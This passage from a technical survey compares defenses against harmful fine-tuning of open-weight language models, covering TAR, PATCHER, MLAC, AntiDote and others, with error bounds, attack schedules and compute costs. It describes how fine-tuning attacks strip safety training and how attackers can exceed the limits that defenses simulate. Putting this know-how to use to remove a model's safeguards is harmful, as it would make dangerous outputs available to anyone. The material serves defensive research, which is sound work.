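The same paper varied the length of PATCHER's simulated attacks. With 50 steps, PATCHER gave little protection against the 2,000-step test attack. Its ASR on AdvBench improved quickly as the length rose to 300 steps, and more slowly after that.

This is a cleaner comparison than TAR's, because PATCHER scores only one attacked point per update, however long the attack is. Longer attacks still use more compute, but the number of defense updates stays the same. The comparison is also better evidence on length than the large gap between PATCHER and TAR in the same paper, because that version of TAR used a different loss, only 250 defense updates, and batches of 4 instead of 64 in its simulated attacks.

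The paper offers a theoretical reason for using longer attacks. Ideally, the defender would follow the true gradient $g$, which shows how changing the released weights affects the safe-answer loss after a test attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps. In practice, the defender uses an approximate gradient $\hat g$ from a simulated attack of $T_{\text{train}}$ steps. The relative error is $\sigma=\|\hat g-g\|/\|g\|$. When the simulated attack is no longer than the test attack, the paper's first proposition gives

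$$\sigma\le\eta\big[M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big]+O(\eta^2)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. $M_-$ and $M_+$ bound how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change as the weights move. $G$ bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one during the part of the test attack that the defender didn't simulate. The first term comes from treating the attack's displacement as a constant, and it remains even if the simulated and test attacks are the same length. The second grows with the difference between their lengths.

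The bound shrinks as the simulated attack gets longer, but by too little to explain the size of the gain. Against a 2,000-step attack, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps reduces the gap by 13%, from 1,950 to 1,700. The whole bound shrinks by less than that because its first term doesn't change. If $M_-$ and $M_+G$ were equal, it would shrink by about 6%.

The paper's proof also contains an exact version of the bound, in which the terms multiply:

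$$\sigma\le(1-\eta M_-)^{-T_{\text{test}}}\,(1-\eta M_+G)^{-(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})}-1$$

Adding 250 simulated steps multiplies the product by $(1-\eta M_+G)^{250}$, which would halve it if $\eta M_+G$ were about 0.0028. The remaining gap of 1,700 steps would then leave the bound above 100. A small enough update is guaranteed to help only if the error is below 1, so a bound above 100 does not provide that guarantee.

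The bound also does not explain why the gains diminish. In its first form, each extra simulated step reduces the bound by the same amount until the simulated attack is as long as the real one. The paper suggests that the gains diminish because the simulated and test attacks use different data, so their paths diverge as they get longer. This is plausible, but the proposition assumes identical data, so it does not cover this case.

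The proof also assumes that the length of each attack step is the learning rate times the gradient norm, which isn't true of the AdamW attacks in the experiments.

A simpler explanation is that the model can learn from a simulated attack only if the attack does some harm. If the model still gives safe answers after 50 steps, the loss at $\theta+\delta$ is low and the defense has little to correct. After 300 steps, the safeguard may have failed, which leaves a larger loss to reduce. Once the attack is long enough to break the safeguard reliably, extra steps would add less. This would fit the fast early improvement and later slowdown, but the paper doesn't report how harmful each simulated attack was.

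A defender could separate the effect of length from that of distance by training one defense against attacks of 50 steps at a learning rate of $6\times10^{-5}$ and another against attacks of 300 steps at $1\times10^{-5}$. Both attacks can move each weight by at most 0.003. If the two defenses were equally robust, distance or harm would matter more than the number of steps. Measuring the ASR after each simulated attack would help separate the effects of distance and harm.

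### Fixed, mixed and rising lengths

A defender also has to decide whether the attack length should change during training. There are three basic schedules:

- Under a fixed schedule, every simulated attack has the same length.
- Under a mixed schedule, the defender trains against several lengths throughout.
- Under a rising schedule, also called a curriculum, training starts with short attacks and moves on to longer ones.

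TAR mixes attack lengths at every update because it evaluates the model partway through each attack as well as at the end. If it evaluates every fourth step, it covers 16 lengths that average 34 steps, about half the full length. The released recipe for refusal weights these evaluations with a linear schedule, so they may not count equally.

PATCHER runs each simulated attack for 300 steps, starting from the newly defended model. As the defense improves, those 300 steps raise the loss on safe answers by less, so the attack becomes weaker by the measure that matters most to the defender.

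None of the experiments discussed here shows whether a curriculum helps these defenses, because none compares a rising schedule with a fixed or mixed one. TAR compared attack lengths in separate training runs, and the experiments with adapted versions of MLAC and SOPHON (a similar method, originally for image models) tested different losses.

One reason raising the attack length gradually could help is that the defender's approximate gradient may be more accurate for short attacks. When the simulated and test attacks have the same length $T$, the error bound above reduces to about $\eta M_-T$, which is eight times smaller for 8 steps than for 64. Early updates could therefore follow a more reliable direction, although they would train the model to resist shorter attacks.

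A rising schedule could also keep the attacks harmful as the model becomes more resistant. The defender might lengthen the attacks whenever the current length no longer removes the safeguard. This would avoid training on attacks the model already resists, and the schedule would depend on whether attacks still work rather than on an arbitrary step count. Starting with short attacks would also save compute.

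But learning to resist short attacks first may not help a model resist long ones. With TAR's early loss function, a model can learn to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack. A curriculum that begins with 8-step attacks could encourage the same solution, which later training would then have to undo. PATCHER's poor results with 50-step attacks also suggest that some short attacks teach the model very little.

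If the curriculum ends with only long attacks, the model might lose some of its earlier resistance to short ones. A long attack passes through the points where shorter attacks would stop, but the defender may never compute a loss there. Scoring intermediate points, as TAR does, would reduce this risk but would also make the curriculum a partly mixed schedule.

Any schedule also has a maximum attack length. Zloczower and colleagues argue that a defender cannot rely on training for more steps than the attacker, because the attacker chooses the attack's length after seeing the released model. An attacker needs to run a 2,000-step attack only once, but simulating it afresh at each of TAR's 750 updates would take the defender 1.5 million steps. A curriculum is therefore useful only if it produces resistance that lasts well beyond its longest simulated attack.

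A fair test would give each schedule the same total number of attack steps. A fixed length of 64 steps over 750 updates uses 48,000 steps. Running 50 updates at each of 15 lengths, from 8 to 120 in increments of 8, uses the same total. The mixed schedule would use these lengths in random order, and the rising schedule would sort them from shortest to longest. If TAR's loss is computed only at the end of each attack, any difference between those two schedules would come from the order alone.

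## Averaging over attacks, preparing for the worst one, or learning the attacker

After choosing which attacks to simulate, the defender still has to decide how to combine their results into one number for training, because a change to the model can help against one attack and hurt against another.

### Three objectives for one list

Let $S_i(\theta)$ be the post-attack score after attack $i$, where lower is safer. (In training, a loss stands in for this score.) If attack $i$ has probability $p_i$, the average objective is

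$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i p_i\,S_i(\theta)$$

Tamirisa and colleagues use an objective of this kind for TAR. The worst-case objective drops the probabilities and looks only at the most successful attack:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_i\,S_i(\theta)$$

A weighted compromise gives the worst attack a share $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

$$\min_\theta\;(1-\kappa)\sum_i p_i\,S_i(\theta)+\kappa\,\max_i\,S_i(\theta)$$

All three also need a retain loss to keep the model useful.

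The objectives can rank two defenses differently. The invented numbers below show accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions after each of three attacks.

| Defense | Attack 1 (%) | Attack 2 (%) | Attack 3 (%) | Average (%) | Worst case (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 28 | 30 | 60 | 39.3 | 60 |
| Y | 42 | 43 | 45 | 43.3 | 45 |

If the attacks are equally likely, X does better on average. An attacker who can choose would use attack 3, and would get 60% against X but only 45% against Y.

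Y can also be the better choice on average if attack 3 is likely enough. If attack 3 has probability $p$ and the other two are equally likely, X averages $29+31p$ and Y averages $42.5+2.5p$. Y has the lower average when $p$ exceeds $13.5/28.5$, or about 47%.

With equal probabilities and the compromise objective, Y wins once $\kappa$ exceeds $4/19$, or about 21%. Attack 3 then has a weight of 21% plus a third of the remaining 79%, which again comes to 47%. A high $p$ keeps the extra weight on attack 3 throughout training, whereas the share $\kappa$ moves to whichever attack is currently doing the most damage.

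### Forecasting attackers who can try again

The probabilities in the average objective amount to a forecast of how often each attack will happen. The average is a sensible measure if each attacker tries once without knowing which attack works best. Someone who fine-tunes a model with the default settings of popular software, and gives up if that fails, is close to this kind of attacker.

More determined attackers can run several attacks on their own copies of the model, test the results and keep the best one. If an attacker picks two of the three invented attacks at random, the better of the two gives an average accuracy of 50.0% against X and 44.3% against Y, so X no longer has the advantage it had when attackers tried only one.

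The more configurations an attacker tries, the more likely they are to find a rare weakness. If a fraction $q$ of attack configurations defeats the safeguard, an attacker who tries $n$ configurations at random succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. With $q=5\%$ and 40 trials, the number that Hossain and colleagues allowed for each model and attack, this probability is 87%. A search that uses the results of earlier trials would probably do better. Yet an objective that averages over attacks gives these configurations only 5% of the weight. After one success, the attacker can also publish the modified weights for many others to use.

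Preparing for the worst case also has a drawback. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, so a long enough attack on the list might succeed whatever the defender does. If attack 3 always reached 60%, the worst-case objective would rate X no higher than a defense with accuracies of 59%, 59% and 60%, so it would not reward better resistance to the first two attacks. The compromise objective would still reward it.

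A defender can move towards the worst case gradually by changing how often training draws each attack. One standard rule is

$$p_i\leftarrow\frac{p_i\,e^{\gamma S_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\gamma S_j}}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how quickly the probabilities change. With equal starting probabilities and $\gamma=0.05$ per percentage point, one update raises the probability of attack 3 from 33% to 70% for defense X, but only to 36% for the more even defense Y.

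VAA applies a similar idea to data instead of attacks. It trains more heavily on the group of safety-training examples on which the model currently does worse, while also applying small changes to the model's weights during training. In Zloczower and colleagues' tests, VAA kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B-beta at or below 0.069 throughout attacks at all three learning rates, which no other defense managed on that model. But the defended model was much less capable from the start, with an average accuracy of 42.5% compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. The tests do not separate the effects of the group weighting and the weight changes.

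### MLAC's learned learning rate

Reweighting a list of attacks cannot add one that is missing from it. The listed attacks can also become less effective during training, since a learning rate that breaks the original model may do little to the defended one. Some defenses therefore train the simulated attacker alongside the model.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed an early version of this in MLAC. Their goal is a model that gives an attacker no head start on a harmful task. For an attacker with $n$ training examples $D_n$, they measure the head start as

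$$\mathcal{E}^{n}(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^r,D_n)\big)$$

where $f$ is a fine-tuning procedure, $\mathcal{M}$ is performance on the harmful task, and $\theta^r$ is a set of random weights. A value of zero or less means that the attacker might as well train a model from scratch. The size of $\mathcal{F}$, the set of procedures, roughly represents the attacker's budget.

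This measure takes the best procedure an attacker can find, but MLAC's training instead samples a procedure from a smaller set, runs it for $K$ steps, and averages the harmful-task loss over those steps. Training also strengthens the simulated attacker by adjusting its learning rate and the final prediction layer it starts with. Each outer update changes these two components to lower the harmful-task loss after fine-tuning, and changes the model's weights to raise it.

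One step of plain gradient descent shows how training can adjust a learning rate. If the attacker moves the weights from $w$ to $w'=w-\alpha g$, the derivative of the new loss with respect to the learning rate $\alpha$ is $-g\cdot g'$, where $g'$ is the gradient at $w'$. The update raises $\alpha$ when $g$ and $g'$ point in similar directions, because the step was too short, and lowers it when they point in opposite directions, because the step went too far.

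On a task with two possible answers, a defender who maximizes the attacker's loss may end up with a model that reliably gives the wrong answer. If that model is wrong 95% of the time, an attacker could swap its answers and be right 95% of the time. Henderson and colleagues designed MLAC to find the best linear correction to the attacker's predictions before computing the loss, so that such a model no longer looks safe.

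The range of attacks is still narrow. MLAC's simulated attacker can change its learning rate and starting layer, but it uses only one learning rate at a time and takes ordinary gradient steps on the defender's data. Averaging the loss over all $K$ steps also rewards fast progress, so training may neglect slower rates that would do more damage in a long attack.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a language model with only about 4 million parameters, using a collection of professional biographies. The model had to stay able to identify a person's profession while becoming hard to fine-tune to identify their gender. The researchers replaced gendered pronouns with "they" because otherwise even a randomly initialized model could learn to identify gender from ten examples.

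After 50,000 training steps, the researchers searched for the best attack with 50 fine-tuning trials, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers to freeze. They chose the attacker's settings on the same data they used to measure its success, which favours the attacker, and repeated the whole search six times. The attacker did about as well with the MLAC model as with a randomly initialized one, whatever the number of examples. An earlier method without an inner loop gave no visible protection. Simulating 16 attack steps during training was enough to keep the attacker's performance near-random, even though the test attacks could run for up to 1,000 steps.

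The search makes this a stricter test than a single attack at fixed settings, but classifying text into two categories with a tiny model is very different from refusing harmful requests as a chatbot. It is also unclear how much the learned attacker contributed. Correcting the predictions improved resistance modestly and lengthening the inner loop improved it a lot, but neither comparison tests the learned learning rate against a fixed or randomly drawn one. Henderson and colleagues leave stronger attackers, including ones that fine-tune small added modules, to future work.

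### AntiDote's network of attacks

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) starts from the worst-case objective. It looks for weights that minimize harm after the most damaging fine-tuning strategy, with a limit on how much general ability the model may lose. The paper calls this problem intractable to solve directly, because every defense update would require a complete search for the best attack. AntiDote replaces the search with a second network that learns to produce harmful LoRA updates in a single pass.

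1. The defended model processes a harmful request, and the attacking network receives the model's internal activations.
2. From these activations, the attacking network computes a LoRA update for each target layer, and the defender adds these updates to the model temporarily.
3. For $k$ steps, the defender keeps the model fixed and trains the attacking network, so that its updates make the model prefer a harmful answer to a safe one.
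4. For the next $k$ steps, the defender keeps the attacking network fixed and trains the model to prefer the safe answer despite the update. In the same steps, the defender trains the model without the update on ordinary text, to preserve its general ability.
5. The defender returns to step 3 and alternates in this way for eight epochs.

The defender also trains its own changes through LoRA, at rank 16, and merges them into the released model. The attacking network is not released.

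The two losses give the defended model a strong training signal when the attack succeeds and a weak one when it fails, and the reverse for the attacking network. Let $d$ be the log-probability of the harmful answer minus that of the safe answer, with the harmful update in place. The attacking network maximizes $\log\sigma(d)$, whose derivative is $\sigma(-d)$. The defended model maximizes $\log\sigma(-d)$, whose derivative has size $\sigma(d)$. At $d=-5$, where the attack has failed, the model's signal is only 0.7% of its maximum and the attacking network's is 99.3%.

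This keeps the two sides in balance as long as the attacking network can improve. If it stops improving, the safety part of the defender's training nearly stops too, even if ordinary fine-tuning would still remove the safeguard.

The form of the updates makes the simulated attacker stronger than a real one in one respect. AntiDote computes a new update for each request, whereas a real attacker has to find one weight change that works for all of them. If $h(x,\Delta)$ is the harm on request $x$ after update $\Delta$, then

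$$\max_{\Delta}\sum_x h(x,\Delta)\;\le\;\sum_x\max_{\Delta}h(x,\Delta)$$

A model that stayed safe under the best update for every request would therefore stay safe under any single update of the same form. This holds only if the attacking network finds nearly the best updates. It also doesn't cover full-parameter attacks, although Sanyal and colleagues' threat model includes them.

The attacking network may also find updates that lower its loss but would not help a real attacker. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers, so an update that makes both very unlikely still achieves a low loss if the safe answer's log-probability falls further. Training against such updates could teach the model to resist damage that no attacker would want to cause.

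### How well AntiDote works

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten defended models on data that was 20% harmful and 80% harmless. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a classifier marked as unsafe. The table shows four of the models and the average over all ten.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning (%) | TAR (%) | Booster (%) | AntiDote (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-0.6B | 31.5 | 24.1 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
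| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 28.5 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2 | 33.0 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Average of ten | 38.6 | 29.0 | 9.6 | 7.4 |

AntiDote has the lowest harmful score on nine of the ten models, all but Aya. But Booster, which simulates a single step, achieves about 93% of AntiDote's average reduction. Since Booster gave no benefit under PATCHER's full-parameter attack, the attack in AntiDote's comparison may have been too mild to show much difference between a learned attacker and a very simple one.

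A second experiment mixed harmful examples into the training data for four ordinary tasks. AntiDote's average harmful score was 6.3%, compared with 7.3% for Booster. On GSM8K, Booster did better, at 6.5% compared with 8.8% for AntiDote.

An ablation provides better evidence for the design. In it, the attacking network received a fixed summary of the request instead of the model's current activations. The table compares both versions with TAR's scores from the ten-model experiment.

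| Model | AntiDote, current activations (%) | AntiDote, fixed summary (%) | TAR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.7 | 33.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.1 | 31.5 | 30.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9.9 | 34.8 | 33.0 |

The information available to the attacking network clearly affects how well AntiDote works. AntiDote's score also varies between experiments (another ablation gives 5.1% for the same Gemma-3-27B set-up), but by far less than the difference here. With the fixed summary, AntiDote does worse than TAR on all three models, and on Llama-3.2-3B it barely improves on plain fine-tuning, which scored 33.7%. A learned attacker can therefore be less useful in training than a short list of real fine-tuning runs.

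The proposed explanation for this result is that attacks based on a fixed summary become outdated as the model changes. This can only be part of the reason, because the defender retrains the attacking network every round in both versions. The fixed summary may also contain too little information to compute a damaging update.

AntiDote also did well on most of a suite of 52 red-teaming attacks, which includes jailbreak prompts and changes to activations and weights. Booster and TAR did slightly better against two kinds of prompt, hypothetical framing and distracting instructions. Training may have produced few damaging updates from activations like the ones these prompts cause, which left AntiDote less prepared for them. This is more plausible than Sanyal and colleagues' suggestion that the prompts work by making the model's activations look harmless to the attacking network, because that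 network isn't part of the released model being tested.

### Prospect theory in KT-IPA

KT-IPA, which Zehua Cheng and three colleagues published in 2025, changes how training values outcomes. Zloczower and colleagues say the method first removes useful structure from the model's activations on harmful inputs, then trains the model with an objective based on prospect theory, which includes an adversarial phase. Valuing outcomes differently adds no new attacks, so the range of attacks the method covers depends on what the adversarial phase simulates.

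Prospect theory is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. Sensitivity also declines with distance from that point, so a loss growing from 30 to 31 hurts less than one growing from 0 to 1. A common formula for the pain of a loss of size $z$ is $2.25\,z^{0.88}$.

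This curve does not favour preparing for the worst attack. If every point of accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing counts as a loss, Defense X in the invented example above has losses of 3, 5 and 35, and Y has losses of 17, 18 and 20. X's total loss is 78% of Y's without the curve and 76% with it, so the curve makes X look slightly better despite its one large failure. A defender preparing for the worst attack would want a curve that bends the other way, such as the square of the loss, which makes X's total about 25% higher than Y's.

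Prospect theory also holds that people tend to give unlikely outcomes more weight than their probabilities justify. Applied to attacks, this would raise the weight of those the defender expects to be rare, which could work in the opposite direction. The effect would differ again if the curve applied to individual answers instead of whole attacks.

### Whether a learned attacker finds what a list misses

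The argument for learning the attacker is that an optimizer can search for weaknesses that nobody has noticed, which a defender cannot list in advance. The search also adapts as the model changes. When training closes one weakness, the attacker's loss rises, and minimizing that loss pushes the attacker towards another weakness.

How much this helps depends on what the learned attacker can express and how well it has trained. Let $\mathcal{A}_\phi$ be the set of attacks that the learned attacker could produce in principle, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all attacks a real adversary could afford. If $\mathcal{A}_\phi$ lies within $\mathcal{A}$, the harm that training measures satisfies

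$$\text{harm from the learned attack}\;\le\;\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}_\phi}\text{harm}(A)\;\le\;\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\text{harm}(A)$$

The defender reduces only the quantity on the left. It can fall because the model has become more resistant, but also because the learned attacker has become worse, which widens the first gap. In AntiDote's ablation with the fixed summary, ordinary fine-tuning still broke the models, which is consistent with a large first gap.

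The second gap comes from the form of the attack, and training the simulated attacker more cannot close it. Zloczower and colleagues argue that all fifteen defenses in their survey, including MLAC, AntiDote and KT-IPA, assume a limited attacker and stop protecting the model when a real attacker exceeds those limits. They tested six defenses, but not these three. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) makes a similar argument about defenses for language and image-generation models. The attackers simulated in these defenses typically use LoRA. A real attacker may need to change only the learning rate, for example from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$, to move the weights out of the region that training protected.

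A learned attacker can also collapse to a single kind of attack, because its loss rewards damage but not variety. Suppose a model has two weaknesses, and fixing either one reopens the other. The attacker exploits the first until the defender fixes it, then switches to the second. This cycle can continue indefinitely, and the released model keeps whichever weakness was open when training ended. Training on a fixed list of attacks is less prone to such cycles because it keeps returning to the same attacks. A defender with a learned attacker can get some of the same benefit by storing earlier versions of the attacker and continuing to sample from them.

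Two checks during training would reveal many of these problems. The defender can occasionally fine-tune a copy of the current model on harmful data. If this does more damage than the learned update, the learned attacker is too weak. The defender can also check for collapse by measuring how similar the learned updates are across requests and over time.

The existing results do not show whether learning the attacker is better than sampling from a good list. AntiDote and TAR also differ in their losses, their data and the form of the defender's updates, so the large difference in their scores could have several causes. A direct test would keep these the same and compare three versions trained with equal compute. One would draw real fine-tuning runs from a list, another would use only learned updates, and a third would divide its training between the two. The test attacks would need to include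 full-parameter fine-tuning, which a network that produces LoRA updates cannot fully imitate.

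## What diverse and strong adversaries cost in compute, stability and usefulness

Simulating more kinds of attack, or longer ones, takes more compute. It can also make training unstable and leave the released model less capable.

### How far a fixed number of attack steps goes

If a defender simulates $n$ attacks of $T$ steps each, training takes $B=nT$ attack steps. With $c$ configurations drawn equally often, each one appears in about

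$$\frac{n}{c}=\frac{B}{cT}$$

attacks. On a fixed budget, doubling the number of configurations halves how often the model meets each one, and so does doubling the attack length.

TAR's biosecurity training runs one 64-step attack for each of its 750 defense updates, a total of 48,000 attack steps. The table shows other ways to allocate the same number of steps.

| Attack length (steps) | Number of attacks | Attacks per configuration, with 6 | Attacks per configuration, with 24 |
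| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 750 | 125 | 31 |
| 300 | 160 | 27 | 7 |
| 500 | 96 | 16 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 24 | 4 | 1 |

The original budget of 48,000 steps would allow only 24 attacks as long as PATCHER's 2,000-step test attack. Training against 24 configurations with 125 attacks each, the number TAR uses per configuration, would take 3,000 attacks. At 64 steps per attack, that is 192,000 steps, four times the original budget.

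These counts assume that training draws each configuration equally often. Tamirisa and colleagues list the six configurations but don't give their frequencies. Their pseudocode samples several attacks per update, but according to their appendix, all of them come from a single run, so each update covers only one configuration. Even with equal probabilities, the counts would vary by chance. Each configuration would typically appear 125 times, give or take 10, or 31 times, give or take 5 or 6, if there were 24 configurations.

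A new learning rate or data order does not increase the compute or memory an attack step needs, but adding such configurations means the model trains less on each of the others. LoRA attacks need less memory per step, while DPO attacks need more computation because they process a safe and an unsafe answer for every request.

Covering combinations of settings uses up the budget fastest. Five learning rates, three optimizers, three data sources, two schedules and two forms of weight update make 180 configurations, and 750 attacks would cover each about four times. But if the defender draws each setting independently, every learning rate appears in about 150 attacks and every optimizer in about 250. That would be enough if resistance to an optimizer at one learning rate carried over to other rates. The tests of TAR and PATCHER mostly change one setting at a time, so they give little evidence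 of whether it does.

Repeating a configuration may also add less variety than the counts suggest. A TAR run on cell-biology passages processes 4,096 examples from the attacker's share of about 6,046 passages. If no passage repeats within a run, any two runs share about two-thirds of their passages.

### TAR's reuse of points along an attack

TAR saves compute by scoring several points along each run as separate attacks. With one point every four steps, running all 16 attacks separately would take

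$$4+8+\dots+64=544$$

steps, so reusing the run makes the attack steps 8.5 times cheaper. The 16 losses still need a gradient each, which adds about a quarter to the number of gradients in the run itself.

This trick varies only the attack length, so a single defense update can't balance resistance to one optimizer, learning rate or data source against resistance to another. That balance has to develop over many updates. With 24 equally likely configurations, each would come up once every 24 updates on average, and the model might lose some resistance to it in between.

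A defender could instead divide the 64 steps among four attack configurations, 16 steps each. Every update would cover four kinds of attack, but the TAR paper's comparison of attack lengths suggests that training against 16-step attacks produces less durable resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues didn't compare these two ways of using the 64 steps.

TAR also needs a lot of memory, even with this saving. For an 8-billion-parameter model, AdamW's running averages take about 64 GB at four bytes per number. The attacker needs a fresh set for every simulated attack, and the defender keeps its own throughout training. TAR moves the defender's set to main memory during each attack. It also computes the gradients from points along the attack run one at a time and adds them up, because computing them together would require holding every point's intermediate results in memory.

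The PATCHER experiments tested the released TAR model because attempts to train TAR on Llama-3-8B repeatedly ran out of memory. *Official Repository for "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs"* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) recommends at least eight 80 GB A100 GPUs for a model of this size.

### PATCHER's reuse of attack vectors

PATCHER saves more compute by keeping one attack vector fixed for 1,000 defense updates. A fresh attack for each update would take 4.5 million attack steps instead of 4,500.

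The drawback is that its entire training includes only 15 simulated attacks. If the defender drew them from six configurations, each would appear 2.5 times on average. With 24 configurations, at least nine would never appear.

The method's second theoretical result concerns how much accuracy the defender loses by reusing an outdated vector. It assumes that the simulated and test attacks both last $T$ steps, and that the defender has already made $k$ updates with the same vector. The relative error of the defender's gradient then satisfies

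$$\sigma(\theta_k)\le B_\eta+\eta^2M_-M_+Tk+O(\eta^3)$$

where $\eta$, $M_-$ and $M_+$ mean the same as in the bound on attack length. The term $B_\eta$, about $\eta M_-T$, is the part of that bound that remains when the simulated and test attacks are equally long. It does not depend on $k$.

The second term contains $\eta^2$ because two small effects multiply:

1. After $k$ updates, the defended weights have moved a distance roughly proportional to $\eta k$.
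2. An attack from the new position would produce a slightly different vector. For each unit of distance the weights have moved, the vector changes by at most about $\eta M_-T$.
3. The old vector therefore leads to slightly the wrong attacked weights, and $M_+$ limits how much this changes the safe-loss gradient.

Whether reuse is harmless depends on $\eta M_+k$, the ratio of the second term to the leading part of the first. With PATCHER's learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$ and 1,000 updates, this ratio is $0.01M_+$. The reuse term is therefore 1% of the leading part if $M_+$ is 1, and equal to it if $M_+$ is 100. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* doesn't report $M_+$.

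The exact bound in the proof grows faster than this approximation. For $M_+=100$, its factor $(1-\eta M_+)^{-k}-1$ is 0.22 after 200 updates, 0.65 after 500 and 1.72 after 1,000, so a vector five times as long would make this factor almost eight times as large.

The proof relies on the same simplifying assumptions as the paper's result on attack length. It also doesn't cover the number of different attacks used in training. A defender could have an accurate gradient for one attack but never simulate the one a real adversary uses.

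The paper tests reuse directly by training versions of PATCHER with three different reuse periods. The table gives the number of attacks for each version, assuming it received 15,000 defense updates.

| Updates per vector | Attacks in training | AdvBench ASR (%) | BeaverTails ASR (%) | HEx-PHI ASR (%) | Average ASR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 75 | 8.8 | 13.9 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
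| 500 | 30 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 | 20.9 |

Increasing the interval between simulated attacks from 200 to 500 updates makes little difference, which fits the paper's claim that reuse has a limited effect within a certain window. Increasing it from 500 to 1,000 raises the average attack success rate by almost half. PATCHER's main results use 1,000, the least robust of the three settings, so the method can be more robust than those results show if attacks are simulated more often.

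The experiment doesn't show whether shorter periods helped because the vectors were fresher or because training used more of them. If all versions had the same number of updates, shorter periods made the vectors both fresher and more numerous. If every version instead ran 15 loops, the number of attacks stayed the same, but the 200-update version received only 3,000 defense updates, which would make its low ASR more surprising.

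To separate freshness from variety, the defender could compute five vectors from the same starting weights, each with different attack data, and switch between them over 1,000 updates. Training would then include 75 attacks, as with a reuse period of 200, but the vectors would become as outdated as they do now. The five attacks could also use different optimizers or learning rates. Each vector has one entry per model weight, which takes about 6 GB for a 1.5-billion-parameter model at four bytes per entry. The defender would therefore probably keep the idle vectors on disk.

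### Measured time and memory

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* measures the cost of several defenses, presumably on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model in its main experiments.

| Method | Time (hours) | Memory (GB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain safety training | 1.00 | 35 |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54 |
| TAR | 2.50 | 71 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44 |
| PATCHER, parallel version | 1.55 | 91 |

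Booster simulates only one attack step at a time but takes the longest, because it repeats that step at every update and computes three gradients where plain training needs one. Simulating a weak attack can therefore take more compute than simulating a strong one if the defender has to do it more often.

The TAR measurement is for the reduced version used in the PATCHER comparison, which has 250 defense updates and 16,000 attack steps in total. The biosecurity recipe has three times as many attack steps and 16 times as many examples per step. Even with the reduced version's smaller batches, the recipe's 750 updates would take about 7.5 hours at the measured speed.

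The parallel version of PATCHER runs attacks and defense updates at the same time on separate GPUs. It takes 31% less time than the ordinary version but uses about twice as much memory in total. If each process had one GPU, the parallel version would use 3.1 GPU-hours instead of 2.25. It suits a developer who has spare GPUs and wants to finish sooner.

Running in parallel also changes the simulated attack. By the time an attack finishes, the defender has updated the model, so the new attack vector is the difference between an attacked copy of an older model and the current one:

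$$\delta=(\theta_{\text{att}}-\theta_{\text{old}})+(\theta_{\text{old}}-\theta_{\text{now}})$$

The first bracket is the change the attack made to the weights, and the second undoes the defender's latest updates. When training starts using the vector, $\theta_{\text{now}}+\delta$ is exactly the older attacked model.

After the standard attack with BeaverTails data, the parallel version's ASR on AdvBench was 19.0%, compared with 18.2% for the ordinary version. On BeaverTails requests, it was 26.1%, compared with 18.1%. The parallel version did worse even though its simulated attacks lasted 500 steps instead of 300.

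PATCHER could probably simulate more varied attacks and still run faster than Booster. Plain training takes an hour for 15,000 steps, so increasing the number of 300-step attacks from 15 to 30 should add about 0.3 hours. Based on the time difference between the two versions of PATCHER, the increase could instead be about 0.7 hours, perhaps because switching between attack and defense also takes time. The total would then be 2.6 to 3.0 hours. The defender could use the additional attacks to halve the reuse period to 500 updates or to train against twice as many configurations.

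### Keeping training stable

PATCHER normally computes half of its loss at the attacked weights $\theta+\delta$, but also tests other values of this share, $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ rises from 0.1 to 1, the ASR after a real attack falls steadily. At $\alpha=1$, however, the defended model may write incoherent answers even before an attack.

With $\alpha=1$, the defender trains only the point $\varphi=\theta+\delta$. If $\delta$ is fixed, this is ordinary safety training of the attacked model, except that the defender releases $\theta=\varphi-\delta$. The loss does not measure whether the model still works after this subtraction.

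The paper's measurements fit this account. They compare the loss on safe answers during the last training loop with the attack vector ($\theta+\delta$) and without it ($\theta$). As $\alpha$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the gap shrinks almost to zero, so the attack vector does hardly any harm. Larger values of $\alpha$ make the gap strongly negative. The model then gives better safe answers with the attack vector than without it, so it depends on a vector that the released version doesn't include.

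A defender who chose $\alpha$ only by the post-attack score would pick the unstable setting. Accuracy on maths problems after fine-tuning would also give little warning, because it stays steady over a wide range of $\alpha$, so the defender also has to read or score the released model's ordinary answers.

In TAR's experiments, some instability came from the loss. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the correct token approaches zero. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC, which raises the attacker's cross-entropy, training diverged under many settings. They had to cap the loss at $\log(128{,}256)\approx11.76$, its value when the model assigns equal probability to every token in Llama-3's vocabulary. Entropy, which TAR raises instead, cannot exceed this value.

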